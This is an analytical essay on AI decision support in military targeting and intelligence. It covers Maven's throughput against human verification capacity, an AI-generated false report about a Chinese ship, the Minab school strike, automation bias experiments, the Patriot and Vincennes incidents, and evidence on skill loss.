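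Even so, Maven probably saves a lot of staff. If a like-for-like count reduced the ratio from a hundred to ten, a force without Maven would still need 200 people where the corps used 20. Figures from the Iran war suggest a gain of that size. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the thousand targets of the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Staffs can prepare an opening day's targets in advance, which favours a high count, but Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reports that the campaign was still striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

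The soldiers in Probasco's study noticed when changing weather made a Maven algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Sometimes they switched algorithms off. They could do this because they still looked at the images closely enough to see that the software was getting worse.

That would be harder at the pace army leaders hope for, a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

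### From reading to checking

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article on military automation, points out that computers created a great deal of new work for people, who had to design applications, build infrastructure and repair faults. The article compares this to cheaper bread increasing the demand for butter and jam. Likewise, verification becomes scarce when recommendations become easy to produce.

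Suppose software makes 60 recommendations an hour, and a person needs five minutes to verify each one. Checking an hour of output would take 300 minutes, so five people would have to work continuously to keep up. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the software makes three errors an hour. Checkers who catch 80 percent of these errors would miss 0.6 an hour, or about 14 a day.

The software can still be very worthwhile. If an analyst would need half an hour to produce each recommendation from the raw material, producing 60 an hour would take 30 analysts, whereas the software requires only five checkers. Human analysts make errors too, so the fair comparison is between 0.6 errors an hour and the number the 30 analysts would have made.

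But faster software cannot reduce the need for the five checkers. At five minutes per recommendation, checking a thousand an hour would take 84 people, about four times as many as the corps's cell of 20. Some obviously bad targets would take less time to dismiss, but the cell still could not give every target close to five minutes.

The number of errors that get through also depends on how the checkers respond when their work changes. All the figures in this table are invented.

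| Situation, with five checkers | Recommendations an hour | Minutes for each check | Errors made an hour | Share caught | Errors that get through an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 5 | 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Twice the output | 120 | 2.5 | 6 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Better software | 60 | 5 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Better software, less attentive checkers | 60 | 5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 |

If the software's output doubles and the force adds no checkers, four times as many errors get through, because the software makes twice as many and the hurried checkers miss twice the share. The force then lacks the capacity to process the information, and its task doesn't need any less of it, so performance drops, as van Creveld predicted.

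Better software helps, but if people become less careful, it helps less than its error rate suggests. At the starting point, each checker meets a wrong recommendation about every 100 minutes. With the better software, that becomes about every eight hours, and anyone would find it hard to stay alert for so long. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton research finding that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, and sometimes relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. Eighty percent may therefore be a generous assumption. Still, fewer errors get through in the last row than in the first, so a commander should want the better software.

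The calculation also holds only if the checkers have independent evidence. Suppose one of the three errors each hour comes from an outdated database entry, and the checkers consult the same database. They will find that the recommendation matches the record and approve it. If they still catch 80 percent of the other two errors, 1.4 errors an hour get through instead of 0.6. Even if they spent ten minutes on each check, they would need other evidence, such as a recent photograph, to catch the outdated entry.

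### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

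An analyst at a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

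The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, a reader could have seen where the claim came from and asked for the manifest. In a standard report, the claim looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Officials learned of the chatbot's part only when they examined the intelligence later, which suggests that the report did not disclose it. The Marine Corps's *Command and Control Theory* warned decades ago that people who get information second hand usually lose their sense of how reliable it is, and that an impressive display makes it seem especially reliable.

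Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the interception. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. They compared the claim with evidence that existed before the chatbot processed it, as a checker should.

The volume of information did not force anyone to rely on AI here. The question concerned one ship and its cargo, and people answered it well enough to stop the operation while the aircraft were in flight. The analyst may have had too many other questions that day, but the reports do not say so. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid spread of AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. If that pressure was why the analyst relied on AI, the technology had added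 to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command that supplied the original intelligence responded to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, it is also unclear what the ship was carrying. Officials told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single framework for verifying such tools' output, and one source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

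A supporter of AI could reasonably reply that human analysts also misread manifests, and that human review worked in this case. But this decision was bound to attract attention, because boarding a Chinese ship could have started a war. Reviewers are much less likely to take a second look at one entry in a list of a thousand targets.

### What is known about AI and the school in Minab

The elementary school in Minab was one of those thousand entries. Most of what is publicly known about AI's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg. In mid-October the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report and planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

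The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Commercial satellite images showed that by 2017 walls separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database for developing targets, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main database, which in February 2026 still wrongly listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

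Bloomberg's sources also said that some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Staffs in earlier conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no one from them reviewed the site.

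The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Public reporting has not established whether Maven put the school on the list, moved it up the ranking or displayed an entry that people had already selected, or how long anyone looked at the entry before approving the strike.

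The claim of "over-reliance on AI" in these reports is therefore about what people expected of the software. If the officials are right, some staff believed that Maven was checking the intelligence, although its maker did not think that was the software's job. Each side could then assume that the other was verifying the intelligence, and the arrangement could fail even if the software worked correctly and the analysts were careful.

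The case can also support using more AI. A program that had compared the 2019 note and the satellite images with the database might have caught the contradiction. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. But the tools can only compare records they can access. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Connecting the two databases would have helped people as well as software.

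People could have made this check. If comparing a target's entry with recent satellite images takes 15 minutes, checking a thousand targets would take 250 hours, or a 40-hour week for seven analysts. Some sites would take longer, and many strikes require more than checking images. Even at an hour per target, though, 25 analysts could have finished in a week.

The checkers may not have had a week. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The deadline came from that order, since the building had been in the same place for years and there was no risk of it moving. The administration could have given the checkers longer by ordering a smaller or later assault, though it would have lost some surprise.

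### Fewer people in headquarters

If software can read and summarise, a headquarters may need fewer people. The War on the Rocks article that reported the Nellis trial proposes a smaller headquarters. Its author thinks that giving every section an AI assistant while keeping the old organisation misses the larger opportunity. The article recommends cutting most deeply among the people who produce information and least among those with the experience to challenge it. An officer's job would then shift from building an analysis to questioning one.

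The cuts would start with collecting data and assembling briefings, which take many hours but little judgment. The next candidate is the running estimate, the assessment that each section of a staff keeps up to date in its own field. The author thinks adding people makes these estimates harder to coordinate, because each new specialty, such as cyber or space, brings expertise but also work that has to fit with every other section's. Eight sections have 28 pairs to reconcile, and twelve have 66.

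A smaller headquarters would also be harder to find and destroy. It needs less equipment, gives off fewer radio signals and can move more easily, which matters when the enemy has drones and long-range missiles. Army planners are already redesigning command posts in this way, partly because of what Ukrainian forces have learned. For a headquarters that would otherwise be bombed, the ability to hide may be a better reason to use AI than any improvement in its plans.

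The author acknowledges that a small staff may lack the depth to cope when a network link fails or a section chief is lost in the middle of a crisis, and that spare people help a headquarters keep working. Suppose a headquarters has ten essential jobs and each person has a 10 percent chance of being out of action, independently of the others. If only one person can do each job, the chance that at least one job has nobody to do it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If two people can do each job, it falls to about 10 percent.

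In Galbraith's terms, those extra people are slack. Cutting them saves money and makes the headquarters easier to hide, but it also makes the remaining staff more dependent on the information system. The proposal does reduce the need for information in one respect, since fewer sections have less to coordinate. Whether the smaller headquarters is more robust than the old one depends on how many of its staff can do each other's jobs.

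It also depends on how good the remaining officers are at spotting a bad plan. One operator at Nellis called the software's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The author expects checking to become harder as models improve, because more coherent writing can conceal a weak assumption. Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. The author calls this a bet the United States should not copy, because officers who cannot challenge the software are easy to deceive through it.

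Keeping the experienced officers while cutting the people below them creates another difficulty. Many of those officers learned to recognise a bad estimate by writing estimates themselves, including some bad ones. A headquarters that hands this work to software will have to find another way to train the officers' successors.

The author wants the Pentagon to test the design in one headquarters first. The trial would need to include days when the data is wrong and key people are missing, because a small staff could look excellent without those problems.

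## Judging first and consulting the machine second

A headquarters can keep its software but change when analysts see its output. An analyst looks at the images, writes down what she thinks they show and how sure she is, and only then opens the machine's assessment. This is the mildest way to rely less on a machine, because the force loses some time but no information.

Having analysts judge before they consult the machine is meant to prevent automation bias, which is following machine advice that is wrong. But it can encourage algorithm aversion, which is rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. An analyst who never changes her first judgment avoids automation bias completely but gets no benefit from the software.

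### Why the order matters

The first figure people see tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 people recruited online saw such a figure, the anchor, either before or after the information they needed for their estimate. The score was the distance between estimate and anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a low score means a strong pull. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. If the truth were 100 vehicles and the anchor 200, those scores would mean estimates of 149 and 132.

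Seeing the anchor later reduced its effect by about a third. The experiment varied only the timing of the anchor. Writing down an answer beforehand, as the analyst does, might help more.

People who judge first can also become anchored to their own answer. Researchers measure the weight people give to advice by dividing the change in their estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If an analyst counts 40 vehicles, the software counts 60 and the analyst settles on 46, the weight is 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the weight typically averages about 0.3. It notes that 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice were well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, so people who judge first tend to give advice too little weight.

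### When two judgments beat one

Suppose the analyst's typical error is *a*, the software's is *b*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. If neither is biased, the average of their two estimates has an expected squared error of (*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)/4. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average's typical error is 71 percent of either one's alone. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 95 percent, so the second estimate adds little. An analyst who sees the software's figure first copies part of its error, which raises *r*.

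If two judges' errors are independent, the plain average of their judgments beats the better judge as long as the worse judge's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better judge's. Beyond that, the better judge should get more weight.

Many military judgments are choices between two answers, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school, and these answers cannot be averaged. Suppose the analyst is right about 80 percent of targets and the software about 90 percent, with independent errors. Of 1,000 targets, they agree and are right on 720, agree and are wrong on 20, and disagree on 260. When they agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. The 260 disagreements contain 80 of the software's 100 errors, so staff can focus their verification on those targets.

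Someone still has to settle the disagreements. The software is right in 180 of them and the analyst in 80. A commander who always backs the analyst will be right 80 percent of the time, less often than the software alone. To do better than the software, the headquarters has to settle more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly. It might manage that with a fresh photograph, but a senior officer's hunch might not be accurate enough.

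Judging first helps only if the analyst's errors are independent of the machine's. At Minab, an analyst who worked only from the outdated main database would have reached the wrong answer before consulting the machine. She would have needed the satellite images to have a chance of disagreeing with it.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future officers treat advice after making their own judgment. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part, and 236 completed the survey for a small course bonus. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

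Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and with immediate feedback. They then judged ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

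In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after each answer and could keep their answer or change it. These conditions differed in whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

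The main results cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of easy trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

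The second and third rows describe the same behaviour. The 3.9 percent is 20 of 516 trials, but the advice was right in about half of the 516, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in those. The 8.3 percent excludes those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

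Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas this description made little difference to the comparison group. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. This suggests much of what the experiment measured was willingness to take advice in general.

### Better judgment about AI, or better at aircraft?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, close to what guessing would produce on a two-way choice, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Some of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

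Adjusting for practice scores should account for differences in ability, and the gap remained after the adjustment. But a score from five aircraft is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably missed some of the difference. Knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets.

The three years between the surveys matter more for attitudes to AI than for recognising aircraft. Chatbots became widely used in that time, so a 2025 sample of the public might have been warier of AI, or more trusting. The researchers argue that the average person's knowledge has not changed enough to matter. Surveying the public again would show whether they are right.

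The figures on rejected advice have a bigger problem, because they seem to include trials where the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. With AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce roughly 520 trials, close to the 516 in the results. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept her answer would therefore count as showing algorithm aversion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns against counting such trials, because when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

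We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice and that half the advice was right. Cadets would then have had a wrong first answer and right advice in about 59 trials, and switched in about 29 of them. For the public, the figures are about 382 and 78. Cadets would therefore have rejected right advice they needed about half the time, and the public about four times in five. The two groups may have differed greatly despite the near-identical 44.4 and 45.1 percent. These estimates are approximate because the time limits could have made first answers less accurate than in practice.

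Even a corrected figure would not show why people kept their answers. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. For example, a cadet who thinks she saw a tapered wing may reject contrary advice whether it comes from software or a person.

Ignoring the advice was also a good policy in this experiment. The advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss, so a cadet who was right 77 percent of the time would have done worse by following it blindly. If the software had been right 95 percent of the time, the same cadet would have made far more mistakes by ignoring it than by following it.

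Every cadet in the experiment judged the aircraft before seeing the machine's advice. The results show that advice can still lead people into a mistake after they have answered, but they don't show how many more people would have made that mistake if they had seen the advice first. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give half the cadets the recommendation before showing them the aircraft.

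### Patriot in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

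The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also blamed the software's overly broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment that its crew did not know about, and the absence of the battery's own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States.

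A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that the Patriot system's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software correctly classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights, a hypothetical rate, it would still mistake about four of them for missiles. Alongside the nine real missiles, those four errors would make nearly a third of its alarms false.

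The case of the USS *Vincennes*, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is in some ways the reverse. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's recordings, which show the airliner climbing steadily at about 380 knots. But in the last minute or so, operators reported that it was descending and speeding up.

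The mistake began when an operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and attributed it to the airliner. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, because his equipment was still pointed there. He announced an F-14. About three minutes later, when the airliner was some 15 nautical miles away, another operator began calling out a falling altitude while his own display showed it rising. The medical experts who advised the inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it.

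The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. Three other people supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were relying on the first report, their support added little information. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

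The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system supplied accurate height, speed and course, which the crew misread or ignored. The first error even involved trusting an electronic reading too much.

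It is also uncertain how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not determine the decision to fire, because the aircraft was approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data.

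The *Vincennes* shows a risk of having people judge first. Its crew made an early judgment and then interpreted the machine's data to fit it. An analyst who has written "rocket launcher" may do the same with whatever the software shows her next. It would help if she also wrote down what evidence would change her mind. For the *Vincennes* crew, an obvious example would have been a steadily climbing aircraft.

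Less deference would probably have saved the Tornado, but not the airliner, whose crew needed to pay more attention to their instruments. In missile defence, it also risks letting real missiles through. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriots a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. If more sceptical crews had overridden half of the four invented false alarms, but also 5 percent of the real alarms, they would have spared two aircraft and let through 0.45 missiles on average. With two people in each aircraft, that would save lives overall only if a missile that got through killed fewer than about nine people.

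### Deference under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds they did half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, experts who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI's advice was wrong.

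Time pressure made such reversals worse, with final estimates further from the truth, but not more frequent. The experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried, and those with more professional experience relied on it less. The 7 percent probably overstates the AI's effect somewhat, because people's estimates vary over a fortnight anyway and no group repeated the task without AI. Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or decreases dependence on automation.

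A larger set of experiments points in a similar direction. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles adapted from a test in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure, while faulty AI lowered accuracy whether or not people were under time pressure. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect. Using the AI also raised people's confidence, even after errors, which would weaken a procedure in which people ask for a second check only when they feel unsure.

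Asking the software to explain its output takes less time than making an independent judgment, but the explanation cannot replace other evidence, just as the confidence level beside a target cannot. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed.

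The exact rates in these experiments should not be applied to military staffs. The cadets' results differed from the public's by a factor of two on the same task, and those of a staff officer with ten years' experience may differ again. Pathologists are perhaps the closest civilian comparison to imagery analysts, since both are trained to judge pictures quickly. But imagery analysts also face an enemy who can build decoys and who, knowing the software, can choose where it goes wrong.

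The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because wrong advice misled experts, cadets and volunteers alike. People may defer to machines even when the stakes are high. In a Volvo test described in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Reliable software may make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The West Point advice was wrong half the time, so participants had little reason to become complacent.

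### Where judging first is practical

Judging first requires raw evidence that a person can read without the software. An imagery analyst can look at a photograph before she sees its label. A Patriot operator, however, sees a track that the software has already classified, and the missile may arrive before he can work out his own answer. If software has chosen which 1,000 of a million images people will see, judging those images first does nothing about the ones it left out.

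For some tasks, people should not intervene at all. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who monitor a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier but keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Like a missile's path, a catapult launch is a physical problem that engineers can test beforehand.

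Where there is time to judge first, the main constraint is labour. At five minutes each, first judgments on 1,000 targets take 83 hours, or about ten analysts working an eight-hour shift. A force could require first judgments for every target near a school or hospital and for a random sample of the rest. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a less laborious method, in which people solve the problem themselves and consult the AI only when they are not confident. This saves time on easy cases, but it would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, because the crew were confident in their mistaken judgment.

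A random sample of 100 targets would take one analyst little more than a shift, plus the time to verify the answers. It would not correct errors in the other 900, but it would show roughly how often the software was wrong, whether it was getting worse, and how often the analysts were right when they disagreed with it. A commander needs that last figure before deciding which judgment to accept. The Pentagon may not be collecting such figures. In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affected their users' judgment. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy them might be why.

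## How human decision-making capacity is lost and kept

Having analysts make their own judgment before they see the software's answer works only while they can still judge without it. Human decision-making capacity requires that skill, enough people who have it, current knowledge of the situation, and someone with the authority to decide, and a force can lose any of these while keeping the rest.

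Suppose a headquarters loses its planning software, and ten planners have to draw up 40 air strikes by hand. They need an hour to learn where everything is, each strike takes one planner half an hour, and a general's approval takes another hour. The total is 1 + (40 × 0.5)/10 + 1 = 4 hours. The table uses invented figures and changes one of them at a time.

| What has gone wrong | Catching up (hours) | Planning (hours) | Approval (hours) | Total (hours) |
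|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The planners are out of practice and take twice as long | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Half the planners have left | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Only the software was following the situation | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| The general is out of contact and nobody else may approve | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

More planners would not help much if nobody knows where friendly troops are, and better training would not help if nobody has the authority to approve the plans. Planners who are out of practice would also write worse plans, an effect the table does not include.

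Knowledge of the current situation is probably the easiest part of decision-making capacity to lose without noticing. An officer who updates her section's running estimate by hand learns the situation as she does so. If software keeps the estimate, as War on the Rocks proposes, she may not know which bridge the engineers closed that morning, even if she is fully trained.

### Why taking over goes badly

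The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation damages operators' skill and current knowledge. Most of her examples came from process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the strange and difficult cases. The machine also takes over the routine work that kept the operator's skills up, so when it fails, someone out of practice has to handle an unusually hard problem.

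Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent months only watching a process may control it like a beginner. An experienced operator normally moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. If this happens during a fault, the operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections, and each further correction adds to their workload.

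Even a well-practised operator who suddenly took over a plant would start badly, because he would have to act on very little information about what it was doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Watching the machine does not keep people ready to take over either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. If a force bought software because it makes better decisions than the staff, the staff will struggle to tell when the software is wrong.

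Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, and a military headquarters differs from a chemical plant. Planners who correct faulty software every day get more practice than an operator whose plant runs smoothly for months. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms keep operators experienced, so the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. If she is right, planners will need more training without the software as it improves, even though that training will seem less necessary.

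### Skill that people had and lost

An experienced planner who stops planning may lose the skill, while a lieutenant who has only used software never acquired it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, similarly distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one, because evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other.

The broadest evidence on lost skill predates modern AI. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill they had learned. After more than a year without use, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people did straight after training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

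Airline pilots also seem to retain hands-on skills better than cognitive ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so these weaknesses are consistent with lost skill, but the experiment does not measure the loss. The findings are still worrying for military headquarters because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

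The direct evidence on AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the unassisted examinations from roughly three months before and after the introduction. The 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

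This looks more like a change of habit than ordinary forgetting. The doctors still did nearly half of the later examinations in the sample without the software, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when the software was on. Doctors who had come to expect a marker might search less carefully without one.

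The drop may also have come from something other than AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could matter a great deal.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a contested first signal, partly because two other measures did not fall significantly. One of these objections is weak, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is in line with the main result but less precisely measured. The stronger objection is that the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

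A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the change from before to after was not statistically significant in either group.

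Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients. The results may also differ because the software did not help the experienced Norwegians, who therefore had little reason to rely on it. The trial does not rule out a moderate loss among them, because its margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not yet establish how large or lasting such harm is.

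Even a temporary loss of decision-making capacity would be dangerous in a headquarters. Staff who need a few weeks without the software to recover would perform worst on the first day, when they may have a battle to run.

### Skill that people never acquired

Experiments on learning are easier to control, because researchers can decide who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants,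 so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

None of the developers knew the library beforehand, so the quiz measured failure to learn a skill rather than loss of an existing one. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The assistant was GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. A better model would leave users with fewer errors to learn from, though it might also explain things better.

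Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Developers who mostly handed over the work averaged between 24 and 39 percent, depending on the pattern of use, while those who asked for explanations or tried to understand the code averaged between 65 and 86 percent. Each average comes from a handful of people, and the participants chose their own approach, so keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

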